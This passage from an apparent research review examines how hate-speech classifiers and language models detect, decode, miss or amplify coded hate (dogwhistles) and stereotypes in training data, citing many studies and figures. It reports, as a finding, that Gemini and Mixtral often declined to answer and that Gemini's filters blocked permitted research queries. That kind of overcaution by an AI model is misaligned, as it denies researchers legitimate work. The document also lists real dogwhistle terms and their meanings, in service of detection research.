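b is a starting value and each w is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in comments labelled toxic. Suppose b is −3, "disgusting" has a weight of 2.5, "Jews" 1.5 and all other words 0. "Jews are disgusting" then scores 0.73 and "Cosmopolitans are disgusting" scores 0.38, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove the first sentence and keep the second.

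Filters trained on labelled comments tend to give group names a positive weight, as Xu and colleagues pointed out. They tend not to do this for code words, because raters often take those words literally. Better-informed raters would only partly solve the problem. In the earlier example of 1,000 pages containing "cosmopolitan", a weight high enough to flag the word by itself would remove 19 harmless pages for every antisemitic one.

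### Replacing a group's name with a dogwhistle

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested how Perspective API handles such substitutions. They took 237 hateful sentence templates from HateCheck, a set of tests for hate speech detectors. Each template had a gap for a group, as in "… are disgusting", which they filled with a standard name such as "Jews", a slur, or a dogwhistle such as "globalists". They did this for racist, antisemitic and transphobic terms, making 7,665 sentences. Perspective scored each for toxicity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity.

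For all three kinds of prejudice, sentences with dogwhistles scored lower on average than those with standard names on all three measures. Slurs, especially antisemitic ones, also had a lower average toxicity score than standard names. The main exception was the N-word, which almost always scored higher than "Black" or "Black people" in the same sentence. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that Perspective may not recognise some of the other slurs as references to groups.

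Perspective may be working as intended when it gives a dogwhistle a low score. It estimates how likely a reader is to perceive a text as toxic, and most readers would take "globalists are disgusting" as an insult to supporters of globalisation. If the low score fairly predicts how readers who don't know the code will react, collecting more labels from the general public would not help much, and developers would need raters who know the codes.

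The experiment probably understates how easily real dogwhistles escape detection. Its templates are openly hostile, and some contain threats or swearing that a classifier can detect regardless of which group is mentioned. Politicians who use dogwhistles generally avoid such language. Hawley's call to end "the cosmopolitan experiment", for example, contains no insult.

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) tested the opposite change, adding slurs to messages that were already hateful. The study used AutoMod, the automatic moderation tool of the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, AutoMod let through up to 94 per cent of the hateful messages, but it blocked all of them once the researchers added slurs.

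### Newer classifiers

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services with more than 5 million queries in 2024. The table compares their results on Civil Comments, a dataset of mostly explicit hate, and on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which focuses on implied hate and stereotypes. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless.

| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implied hate missed | Harmless text flagged in the implied-hate test |
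| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft Azure | 28% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective API | 21% | 55% | 22% |

Every service missed a larger share of implied hate than of explicit hate. Google missed the least, but only by flagging half of the harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues also found that the services often relied on words for groups, such as "black", to predict hate. This helps explain why they overlooked attacks that named no group and flagged harmless statements about minorities.

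Implied hate is a broader category than coded hate. One example, from another of the study's datasets, is the statement that a person's worth depends on the melanin in their skin. Any careful reader can work out what that means, but understanding "Skype" on 4chan requires knowing the code. A classifier could therefore do much better on tests of implied hate and still miss dogwhistles.

Large language models can do better than these services, though they still make many mistakes on hate. Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages. Perspective found 51 per cent of the toxic pages. GPT-4o, using a prompt the researchers refined for it, found 79 per cent. For hate and violence alone, GPT-4o found only 61 per cent, and 27 per cent of the pages it flagged were mistakes. It had particular difficulty with pages that report someone's hateful statement without endorsing it.

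These results also depended heavily on the model. With the same prompt, Google's Gemma 2 found 23 per cent of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues trained a much smaller classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels to filter large collections. HarmFormer found 44 per cent of the pages that GPT-4o had labelled toxic for hate and violence.

Tests like these contain far more hate than ordinary text does, which makes classifiers look more precise than they would be in use. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided this problem by using 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, labelled by trained native speakers. On average across eight languages, 0.29 per cent of tweets were hateful. None of the classifiers they tested, including Perspective and GPT-5.1, could find most of the hate without also flagging a lot of harmless text.

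Hateful text is hard to filter largely because it is rare. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of hateful documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. In a sample like the one from Dolma, with 100 hateful documents among 200,000, it would catch 90 but also flag about 2,000 that were neither hateful nor extremist, so about 96 per cent of the documents it removed would be removed by mistake.

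Wrongly removing harmless text is less of a problem for a developer than for a social network, because losing 1 per cent of a huge training set does little harm to the model overall. Tonneau and colleagues found that about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2 per cent of tweets with the highest scores. If hate were similarly concentrated among the highest-scoring web pages, a developer could remove half of it by discarding a small part of the data. But the filter would wrongly remove more text that uses minority dialects or names minority groups, since classifiers tend to flag both. The remaining hate would probably also be more coded than the hate removed, since codes lower a text's score.

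### The unmeasured share of coded hate

None of these audits measured how much of the hate in training data is coded. Nikolaev and Mattheis say the texts Mattheis read contained a mixture of hateful and coded language, but they give no separate figures. Mendu and colleagues sort pages by subject and by whether they promote harm, so an openly antisemitic page and a coded one would go into the same category if GPT-4o recognised both.

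Researchers could use existing tools to measure how often known coded terms are used as code in training data. They could search a training collection for the 340 terms in the Mendelsohn glossary, draw a random sample of pages for each term, and ask experts which pages use it as code. This would show, for example, whether "globalist" is an antisemitic code on one in five of the pages where it appears or one in 500. It would miss codes that outsiders haven't noticed yet.

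Experts would also have to read a lot of text for such a count, since even ten pages per term would mean 3,400 pages. Language models could do much of this reading only if they can recognise the hidden meanings.

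## Whether models recognise hidden meanings

A language model could do most of the reading for a researcher counting coded hate in training data, provided it can distinguish "globalist" used to mean a supporter of free trade from "globalist" used to mean a Jew. Recognising a code in running text (noticing) is a different skill from explaining it on request (decoding). A third skill is keeping the code out of the model's own writing (avoiding).

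People often have one of these abilities without the others. Someone who could explain the coded meaning of 88 if asked may overlook it in a username, and a journalist who knows the history of "inner city" may still use the phrase to describe a neighbourhood. Most published tests of models measure decoding or noticing, and a good score on either is weak evidence that a model avoids coded language in its own writing.

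### Decoding a term on request

Mendelsohn and colleagues ran an early large test of whether a model could decode dogwhistles, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They asked it what 480 forms of the terms in their glossary mean, worded the question 12 ways for each form, and collected 5,760 answers. Most wordings began with one of five definitions of a dogwhistle, and half asked what the term "secretly" means. Mendelsohn read every answer and judged whether it contained the hidden meaning.

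When the prompt included neither a definition of "dogwhistle" nor the word "secretly", only 8.5 per cent of GPT-3's answers gave the hidden meaning. The figure rose to 29.6 per cent with "secretly", 43.7 per cent with a definition, and 54.3 per cent with both. The lowest figure probably understates GPT-3's ability to recognise hidden meanings, since a person who gets no hint will also give the dictionary meaning of "cosmopolitan". For 80.3 per cent of the dogwhistles, at least one answer was right.

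GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning in 56.0 per cent of answers about formal terms, the kind a politician might use, but in only 29.4 per cent of answers about terms from the internet. It did worst on transphobic terms. Mendelsohn and colleagues suggest that many of these are recent, and that people often put them in screen names and profiles as emoji, so GPT-3 may have seen few of them.

The researchers also asked GPT-3 to list dogwhistles. Over many attempts it named 153 of the 340 in the glossary, including 69.4 per cent of the formal terms but only 12.9 per cent of the online ones. The triple parentheses were the only symbol it produced.

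These are old results from an old model. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test with vocabulary from two extremist forums, the white supremacist site Stormfront and the misogynist site Incels. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 to define words that experts had confirmed as in-group language, and experts then graded 2,400 of its definitions as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

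Llama defined 44.7 per cent of the Incels terms correctly when the prompt contained only the term and a general definition of in-group language. With full instructions and ten posts that used the term, it defined 90.3 per cent correctly. Ten posts helped less with Stormfront's terms, of which it defined 73.5 per cent correctly. Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, and context cannot reveal that KLASP stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Examples could also mislead. All ten posts that the researchers supplied for "Apache", which refers to a transphobic meme, were about real helicopters.

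In a separate task, de Kock and colleagues asked seven models whether a given word was in-group language. The example posts, which had helped Llama explain coded words, were much less useful here. With them, most models caught more of the real in-group words but also wrongly flagged more ordinary ones, so their overall scores did not consistently improve.

### Noticing a code in a sentence

Mendelsohn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on five real messages from their glossary. It correctly identified and explained "cosmopolitan elite" in Hawley's speech and "inner city" in Ryan's. It did worse on "did you see Kyle?", which white supremacists use because "see Kyle" sounds like "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 labelled the message covertly white supremacist but missed the phrase and gave a false explanation. Five messages is a very small sample, and the prompt instructed GPT-4 to identify "the dogwhistle", so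 it did not have to determine whether there was one.

*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* reports a fairer test. Its 100 passages came from the glossary, Reddit and the US Congress. Half contained no dogwhistle, though some of these used a glossary term in its ordinary sense. Four models had to detect whether each passage contained a dogwhistle and, if so, identify and define it. For comparison, 62 crowdworkers did the same task, choosing terms and definitions from a list. The table shows accuracy for the crowdworkers, and for the models when the prompt included a few worked examples.

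| | Is there a dogwhistle? | Which words? | What do they mean? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdworkers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 65.7% | 60.6% |
| Mixtral | 81.0% | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini | 86.7% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

All four models outperformed the non-expert crowdworkers, but their accuracy fell as the task became more specific. A model sometimes correctly classified a passage as containing a dogwhistle but picked out a different provocative phrase. A moderator who saw only the yes-or-no answers would overestimate how well the models had interpreted the passages.

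*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* concluded that models were not yet reliable enough at recognising hidden meanings, so it used an easier task. The model received a term, its coded meaning and about ten passages containing the term, and had to identify which passages used it as code. The study repeated the question up to five times and kept only the labels that stayed the same. In a test with 13 terms, up to 96.2 per cent of the passages that GPT-4 labelled as coded were coded. Discarding inconsistent labels meant missing some coded uses, which was acceptable because the aim was to collect clear examples.

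Gemini and Mixtral did badly, partly because they often declined to answer. Gemini's software blocked answers about passages containing "terrorists" or "groomers", even after the researchers had relaxed its safety settings. Safeguards against producing hateful text can therefore make a model less useful for detecting it.

The researchers then ran GPT-4 on about 100,000 passages that contained a glossary term, asking three times about each. This produced a dataset of 16,550 coded examples covering 298 dogwhistles. They checked 400 of these by hand and found that 85.3 per cent matched the glossary meaning, or 89.4 per cent counting terms that carried a different coded meaning. At the lower rate, around 2,400 of the 16,550 examples would be wrong.

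As with hate speech classifiers, precision falls when the target is rarer than it was in the test set. If half of the test passages were coded but only a fifth of the ordinary passages were, precision would fall from about 96 to 85 per cent even if the error rates stayed the same. The wider range of terms may also have made the task harder.

This method could automate much of the reading needed to count known codes in training data. The count would be too low because the method discards uncertain cases. To estimate the shortfall, experts would have to check a sample of the rejected passages.

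### Finding codes that nobody has listed

*Making FETCH! Happen* tests whether software can find unlisted codes. A program receives a large collection of posts and a fifth of the known dogwhistles that occur in it, and must find the rest. The three collections were Reddit posts from the *Silent Signals* dataset, all of which contain a dogwhistle; about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right; and 7 million tweets, a million of which contained a glossary term.

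Two figures matter here. Precision, P, is the percentage of the program's suggestions that are right, and recall, R, is the percentage of the remaining dogwhistles that it finds. The benchmark combines them in a score that gives more weight to precision, to spare human reviewers from reading long lists of wrong suggestions:

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

Older methods, which look for words used in similar contexts to known dogwhistles, scored no more than 6 out of 100 on any collection. The researchers' own system, EarShot, first finds posts similar in meaning to those with known dogwhistles. In one version, a language model then lists any dogwhistles in those posts. On Reddit, the best model had a precision of 20 per cent and a recall of 56 per cent, for a score of 23.

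Results on Twitter were far worse. Llama 3.1 found 60 per cent of the remaining dogwhistles, but less than 1 per cent of its suggestions were right. For a more cautious version of EarShot, 10 per cent of suggestions were right, but it found only 1.5 per cent of the dogwhistles. This version first used a hate speech classifier to discard posts that looked harmless, which tends to discard the subtler codes too.

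Discovery is harder than the *Silent Signals* task because the program has neither the term nor its meaning to start from. It has to consider every word and phrase in millions of posts, nearly all of which are innocent. *Making FETCH! Happen* identifies three kinds of dogwhistle that its systems tended to miss:

- emoji, such as the milk emoji and the "OK" hand sign;
- terms with common ordinary uses, such as "Federal Reserve";
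- recent terms, such as "jogger", a racist code that dates from the 2020 shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running.

The benchmark counts a suggested term as correct only if it is in a published glossary, so it marks real codes that the glossary lacks as mistakes. The models may also have seen the glossary in training, which would make them look better at discovering codes than they are. The models tested were small, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and larger current models would very likely do better. A convincing test, however, would have to use codes that appeared after a model's training ended.

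### Newer tests

Newer models still benefit from being told what to look for. *Beyond Surface Forms* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 on 2,000 hand-labelled TikTok and Bluesky posts, which included harmless algospeak as well as other coded language. The researchers compared prompts containing their classification of encoding methods with prompts containing one of four older classifications or none. The paper's own classification worked best for all three models, but it raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 3.8 percentage points over the best alternative.

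Models face a similar problem with coded complaints in Chinese reviews, which aren't hateful. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but also flagged many ordinary ones, while a small Qwen model wrongly flagged the fewest. The best model for detecting codes therefore depends partly on whether it is worse to miss coded reviews or to flag ordinary ones.

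Two studies of antisemitic text describe the mistakes in more detail. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested eight open models on 11,315 tweets, 17 per cent of which human annotators had labelled antisemitic. The annotators used the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which many governments have adopted but which critics say can restrict criticism of Israel. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters performed best, scoring 0.66 out of 1 on F1, a measure that gives equal weight to precision and recall.

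To get that score, the researchers ran the model 30 times on each tweet and took the majority answer. Their prompt also told it to look for sarcasm, coded language and quotation, and to consider whether the tweet's author was spreading antisemitism or drawing attention to it. These instructions mostly helped. Telling models to check the tweet against the official definition seems to have made most of them slightly worse.

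Patel and colleagues then examined 260 tweets that all eight models had got wrong. In many cases, the models had reacted to a word regardless of how it was used. They flagged a tweet from a fan who was sorry to have missed a giveaway in honour of the baseball player Kiké Hernández, because his nickname resembles a slur. They also flagged a tweet that mocked conspiracy theories about George Soros.

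Other errors may be due to missing context. One tweet said that a French broadcaster had fired a Palestinian journalist for exposing Israeli crimes. The annotators labelled it antisemitic, but none of the eight models did. The annotators could look at images, links and replies, whereas the models were given only the text. In some of these cases, the models responded that more context was necessary, and Patel and colleagues agreed.

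In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) tested whether two older models, GPT-4o and a small version of Llama 3.2, could recognise reports of antisemitic events. GPT-4o recognised over 90 per cent of the incidents in databases compiled by two organisations that track antisemitism, the AMCHA Initiative and the Anti-Defamation League. It labelled none of the invented reports of harmless Jewish events, such as a folk dance class, as antisemitic.

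These reports often state what a reader would otherwise have to infer. One describes chalk writing that read "Ye was Right" and explains that this refers to antisemitic comments by a rapper. GPT-4o did much worse on real newspapers. Experts had found antisemitic incidents in 19 of 224 student newspaper articles. GPT-4o flagged 10 of these and 27 others, giving a precision of 27 per cent and a recall of 53 per cent. Both figures are rough because there were so few incidents, but the difference from the databases is large.

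Defining each category in the prompt helped GPT-4o with some of the more allusive material, much as definitions had helped GPT-3. Its F1 score for recognising historical antisemitic tropes rose from 62 to 75 per cent. In the "Ye was Right" report, it linked the phrase to those tropes only when the prompt included the definitions.

Whether a model recognises hidden meaning can also depend on the language of the question. For *Lost in Translation*, released in July 2026, the ADL asked GPT-5, Gemini 3-Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 eight questions about the Iran war, each ten times in English and ten times in Persian. One question was whether recent US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike", a common insult in Persian. In English, Gemini called the term an antisemitic trope. In Persian, it mostly answered as though the question were about international relations. In one Persian answer,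 it noted that the word often describes bad moral qualities, then turned to "geopolitical strategies and national interests".

The ADL found that all four models named and rejected antisemitism less readily in Persian than in English. It suggests this is because English web text contains far more material that explains and condemns antisemitic language, while Persian text more often just uses it. This explanation fits how pretraining works, but part of the gap may be a general weakness in Persian. The Persian answers were also shorter and less current, and some read as if the war had not begun.

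The comparison does not measure the size of the gap. The ADL's researchers read the answers and described the differences, starting from summaries by GPT-4.1. They read the Persian answers in machine translation, and a native speaker checked a sample of 20. The stated design should have produced 640 answers, but the report gives a total of 800. "Jewlike" is an open insult in Persian, not a code, so the example mainly shows that a model can recognise a prejudice in one language and overlook it in another.

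The ADL also runs a much larger evaluation, its AI Index, which covers six models and more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025. JNS, a Jewish news agency, reported that all six had gaps in how they responded to antisemitic and extremist content. Grok performed worst, according to the OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026).

### What the results say about understanding

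Defenders of the stochastic parrot view can easily explain GPT-3's results. A model can repeat a web page's explanation of a coded term without understanding it, and GPT-3 did best on formal terms, which journalists and academics have written about most.

The *IYKYK* results are harder to explain this way. Llama defined words much better when it was given posts that used them, which suggests that it worked out their meanings from use, as a newcomer to the forum would. But the posts may only have helped the model retrieve definitions from its training data. Bender and Koller would argue that, even if it did use the posts to work out a definition, it was still only relating words to other words.

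Some errors also look like parroting. Llama interpreted "going ER" in an Incels post as extreme distress or rage. This reading is fluent and fits the sentence, but the phrase means committing mass murder, after the killer Elliot Rodger.

A person who had never visited the forum might make the same mistake. These tests mostly measure familiarity with particular groups, which limits what they can show about understanding. Dogwhistles work because competent speakers miss them. The crowdworkers in the *Silent Signals* test did worse than every model, but that doesn't mean they don't understand English.

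The *Silent Signals* prompts left out who had written each passage. In McCready's account, listeners rely on the speaker's persona, so a better test would keep the words the same and change the speaker. Researchers could attribute one sentence about "cosmopolitans" to a travel writer, a senator and a user of a neo-Nazi forum, then check whether a model's interpretation changed as an informed reader's would.

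Even without such a test, it seems likely that models can sometimes interpret codes rather than only repeat them. However, their interpretations seem unreliable, particularly for new terms and when nothing in the prompt suggests that a code may be present.

### Whether a model uses the codes it can explain

All of these experiments tested how well models interpret dogwhistles. None measured how often a chatbot uses them when asked for ordinary writing, so they don't show whether a model that can decode a term also uses it unprompted. Mendelsohn and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could list dogwhistles on request, but they left the effect on tasks such as story writing to future research.

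The closest evidence is about stereotypes. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes* reports that a study by the Israeli academics Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman found historical antisemitic tropes in current AI systems. *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) reports that popular chatbots were more likely to associate Jewish people with privilege and dominance, and less likely to associate them with warmth. A model with those associations might be more inclined to write about a "cosmopolitan elite", but the associations do not show that it uses such coded phrases in finished text.

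A model's ability to explain a coded term probably doesn't determine whether it avoids using the term. A model asked for a campaign speech about crime may well write "law and order" and "inner city", because politicians often do. It might correctly explain the racial meaning of both phrases if asked, but writing the speech doesn't require that knowledge. Conversely, a model that cannot explain KLASP is still very unlikely to write it, because the acronym hardly ever appears outside Klan circles.

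Researchers could test this by giving models thousands of everyday writing tasks that don't mention codes, such as speeches, news summaries and short stories. They would search the results for glossary terms and ask experts which uses a member of the in-group would read as code. They would then compare the results with texts people wrote on the same topics. Finally, they would ask each model to explain the terms it had used.

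Such a test would need many texts. If one in 1,000 contained a coded use, researchers would need about 3,000 for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The experts would also have to judge whether phrases such as "inner city" were coded, with no speaker whose record might show what was meant.

A developer could have the model check its own drafts for coded language before the user sees them. This would work only if the model noticed the codes, and models are much less reliable at noticing a code than at explaining one they are asked about. A lenient check would miss new codes, and a strict one would flag ordinary sentences about bankers, a word sometimes used as code for Jews.

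## Whether models mirror the bias in their data or amplify it

A model that writes "cosmopolitan elite" in a campaign speech might use the phrase about as often as human speechwriters do, or much more often. Changing the training data should be enough to fix the problem if models only reproduce the bias in it, but if they amplify that bias, even carefully chosen text could lead to output more biased than the text itself. Most of the evidence concerns stereotypes about gender and jobs, because researchers can measure these by counting words such as "she" and "nurse".

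### How a model learns which words go together

During pretraining, a model lowers its loss partly by learning which words tend to appear near each other. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words, u and v, appear together than they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v)) ]

Here P(u) and P(v) are the shares of passages that contain each word, and P(u, v) is the share that contains both. If the words were unrelated, P(u, v) would equal P(u) × P(v) and the PMI would be 0. Each additional point means the words appear together twice as often relative to chance.

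Suppose a collection has a million passages, of which 10,000 mention Italy, 2,000 contain "lazy" and 1,000 contain "diligent". By chance, "Italy" would share 20 passages with "lazy" and 10 with "diligent". If it shares 80 with "lazy" and 20 with "diligent", the PMIs are log₂(80/20) = 2 and log₂(20/10) = 1. The difference of 1 means the association with "lazy" is twice as strong, after adjusting for "lazy" being more common.

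PMI does not account for what the passages say. An article debunking the stereotype that Italians are lazy raises the figure as much as a joke that repeats the stereotype. Likewise, an article explaining the antisemitic use of "cosmopolitan" strengthens that word's statistical link to Jews.

### When bias appears during pretraining

Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. They mainly used two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, made up of sentence pairs. One sentence expresses a stereotype, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", and the other counters it, for example by replacing "lazy" with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for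 length, so a score of 50 means no overall preference.

For OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, the scores rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, or about 6.8 per cent of pretraining. In a second run with more frequent checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46 per cent before any training to 52 per cent at step 4,000, 56 per cent at step 10,000 and 58 per cent at step 20,000. An untrained model has learned nothing about any group, so the starting score of 46 suggests that a difference of a few points from 50 need not reflect a learned stereotype.

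Overall scores then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training. An experiment that transplanted internal activations between base and post-trained models suggests that the underlying associations also remained.

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models pick up stereotypes because these are common word patterns, learned along with the rest of the language. To test this, they estimated PMI from samples of each model's own training data, counting two words as co-occurring if they appeared within 40 words of each other. For each benchmark pair, they calculated how much more strongly the sentence's subject was associated with the stereotyped word than with the alternative. They checked whether the model tended to favour the stereotype in pairs where this difference was larger, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

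Untrained models showed no such correlation. From training step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently positive on both benchmarks, for OLMo 2 1B and for Pythia 1B, which was trained on different data. This is good evidence that models partly mirror the word patterns in their data, although a correlation cannot prove that those patterns caused the preferences. OLMo's CrowS-Pairs score also had a correlation of 0.90 with its skill at predicting the last word of a passage, but that figure is less informative because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

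None of this shows whether the models amplify bias, because the bias score is the share of pairs in which a model favours the stereotype, however slightly. Suppose the training text favours the stereotype by 51 to 49 in every pair. A model that reproduced those proportions exactly would score 100 per cent, and so would a model that amplified them to 90 to 10.

Yahia and colleagues also tried a multiple-choice benchmark but found it unreliable early in training. Some models had a strong tendency to pick particular answer letters, which could make their bias appear close to zero.

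### Random seeds and data recipes

A random seed sets the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the model's starting parameters. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in their seeds. The final scores were similar, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.8 on StereoSet. But for stereotypes about physical appearance, the highest and lowest CrowS-Pairs scores were 19.4 points apart, compared with 3.9 points for the whole benchmark. That category has only 72 pairs, so the gap is 14 pairs. Claims that a model is especially biased about one small category therefore need evidence from more than one training run.

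They also compared 25 models, each with a billion parameters, that differed in their pretraining data. The effects of changing the data were hard to predict. Removing Reddit from one dataset brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A mixture of two datasets scored 63.5 per cent on StereoSet, higher than either dataset alone (61.0 and 61.9 per cent).

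Filtering also had mixed effects. When the developers of these models kept only the 10 per cent of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest, the CrowS-Pairs score rose by 3.7 points for one web corpus, Falcon+CC, and fell by 1.9 points for another, DCLM-Baseline. The StereoSet score rose for both, by 2 points and 1 point respectively. The fall on CrowS-Pairs is therefore weak evidence that filtering reduced bias. It is also close to the difference of about 1.7 points that would be typical between two runs on identical data, if these models vary between random seeds as much as the Pythia models did.

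Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pretraining, but their data recipes don't provide a simple way to do it. The filter selected text for quality, not for a lack of stereotypes, so a more targeted approach might still work.

### Why the baseline decides the answer

Since amplification is an increase over the training text, any measurement of it depends on which training text researchers use for comparison. An older study of an image generator shows how much this choice can matter. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, used a measure based on a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues. For a given job, it is

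A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of generated images that show women and T is the percentage of training images that do. A positive value means that the model has moved further from an even split than its data.

Women made up 25 per cent of the people in the training images of engineers and 10 per cent in the generated images. This gives an apparent amplification of A = 40 − 25 = 15 points. However, the prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", never mentioned gender, whereas many training captions did. Among training images whose captions also left gender out, 10 per cent showed women, so A is 0 against that baseline.

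The two baselines differ because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender of 68 per cent of female mechanics but 30 per cent of male ones. Across 62 jobs, average amplification was 12.6 points when Seshadri and colleagues compared the output with all captions that named the job. It fell to 8.7 points when they excluded captions that mentioned gender, and to 4.4 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts. When they used the training captions as prompts, very little amplification remained.

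The same problem can arise with text. People write "female engineer" more readily than "male engineer", so a count of all sentences about engineers includes many women whose gender the writer stated explicitly. The prompt "The engineer said that" gives no gender, so a model's continuations of it should be compared with training passages that have not yet indicated the engineer's gender.

Suppose women make up 40 per cent of the workers in a job, 30 per cent of the people in all training passages about it, and 25 per cent of the people in the passages that resemble the prompt. If the model writes about a woman 25 per cent of the time, it amplifies the imbalance by 15 points relative to the workforce and by 5 points relative to all the training passages. Relative to the passages that resemble the prompt, it reproduces the imbalance without amplifying it. All three comparisons can be useful,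 but only the last isolates what the model and its software add.

### How sampling can amplify a pattern

As in the earlier example of nurses, software that favours likely words can amplify a bias that the model has learned exactly. Developers often control how strongly it favours them with a setting called temperature, T, which changes each probability pᵢ to

p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay the same. A temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely word.

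Suppose that 70 per cent of the continuations of some phrase in the training data are stereotyped, and that the model has learned that proportion exactly. At a temperature of 0.5, the exponent 1/T is 2, so the stereotyped share becomes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84.5 per cent.

| How the software chooses | Stereotyped continuations |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature 1 (exact sampling) | 70% |
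| Temperature 0.7 | 77% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 84.5% |
| Always the likeliest word | 100% |

A low temperature makes the most common continuation even more common, whether or not it is a stereotype. If 30 per cent of continuations were stereotyped, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce their share to 15.5 per cent. If a coded use made up 5 per cent of continuations in everyday writing, its share would fall to about 0.3 per cent. But if the prompt resembled an extremist forum where the coded use was already the usual continuation, the same setting would make it more common.

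Sampling can also affect later models. If 20 per cent of the next training corpus is text sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and the rest is human text like the original, the stereotyped share rises from 70 to about 72.9 per cent:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 84.5% ≈ 72.9%

If every later corpus uses the same mixture, the share levels off at about 73.8 per cent, because the human text keeps pulling it back towards 70. With no human text, the share would rise to 84.5 per cent in the first generation, 96.7 per cent in the second and 99.9 per cent in the third.

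This calculation makes several assumptions:

- There are only two possible continuations, one stereotyped and one not.
- Each model learns the share in its data exactly.
- Human text stays at 70 per cent, and synthetic text covers the same topic equally often.
- Nobody filters the output or trains the model to avoid the stereotype before the text enters the next corpus.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for today's chatbots. If post-training reduced the stereotyped share of a model's output to 50 per cent, and that output made up 20 per cent of the next corpus, the stereotyped share of the corpus would fall from 70 to 66 per cent. Synthetic text can therefore make a stereotype less common in training data as well as more common.

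### Comparing models with their training text

Few studies compare a model's output with its own training text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) does so for OLMo 7B and its pretraining data, Dolma. The researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words, such as "she" and "his", in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones.

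They then generated over 3 million texts from prompts such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They kept the texts that used words for only one gender and compared the share about women with the share in Dolma.

| Model | Women's share of output compared with Dolma | Average distance from an even split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma itself | – | 0.25 |
| OLMo 7B, base model | 8.5 points lower | 0.35 |
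| After training on example answers | 10.5 points higher | 0.21 |
| After further training on preferences | 27.1 points higher | 0.25 |

The base model amplified the under-representation of women. Its share of women was 14 percentage points lower than Dolma's in installation and repair jobs, and 16 points lower in farming, fishing and forestry. In cleaning jobs, it was nearly 3 points higher.

The result in the last row again depends heavily on the measure. The final model wrote about women far more often than they appeared in its pretraining data, yet it was as far from an even split as Dolma, because it now over-represented women in most jobs. Some stereotypes also remained, with women's share rising by 52 points in the sciences but by only 10 in construction.

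Part of the gap between Dolma and the base model may come from how the two were compared. Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words in Dolma's sentences, but classified whole texts in the model's output and discarded those that mentioned both genders. Dolma also includes phrases such as "female engineer", which the prompts do not, so Seshadri and colleagues' objection may apply here too. The prompts may also explain part of the difference between the base model and the later ones, since the base model completed sentences while the others answered requests.

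Changing the temperature to 0.7, or excluding unlikely words, made little difference. These settings and the type of prompt explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in women's share. This is somewhat surprising, because a temperature below 1 makes likely words even more likely. The differences between occupations may be so large that they hide a modest average effect. A person's gender in a long text also depends on many word choices.

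*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found bias in a similar overall direction in models trained on much less text. The text mentioned men more than women, and the models were skewed towards men. This fits either mirroring or amplification, since both would skew a model in the same direction as its data.

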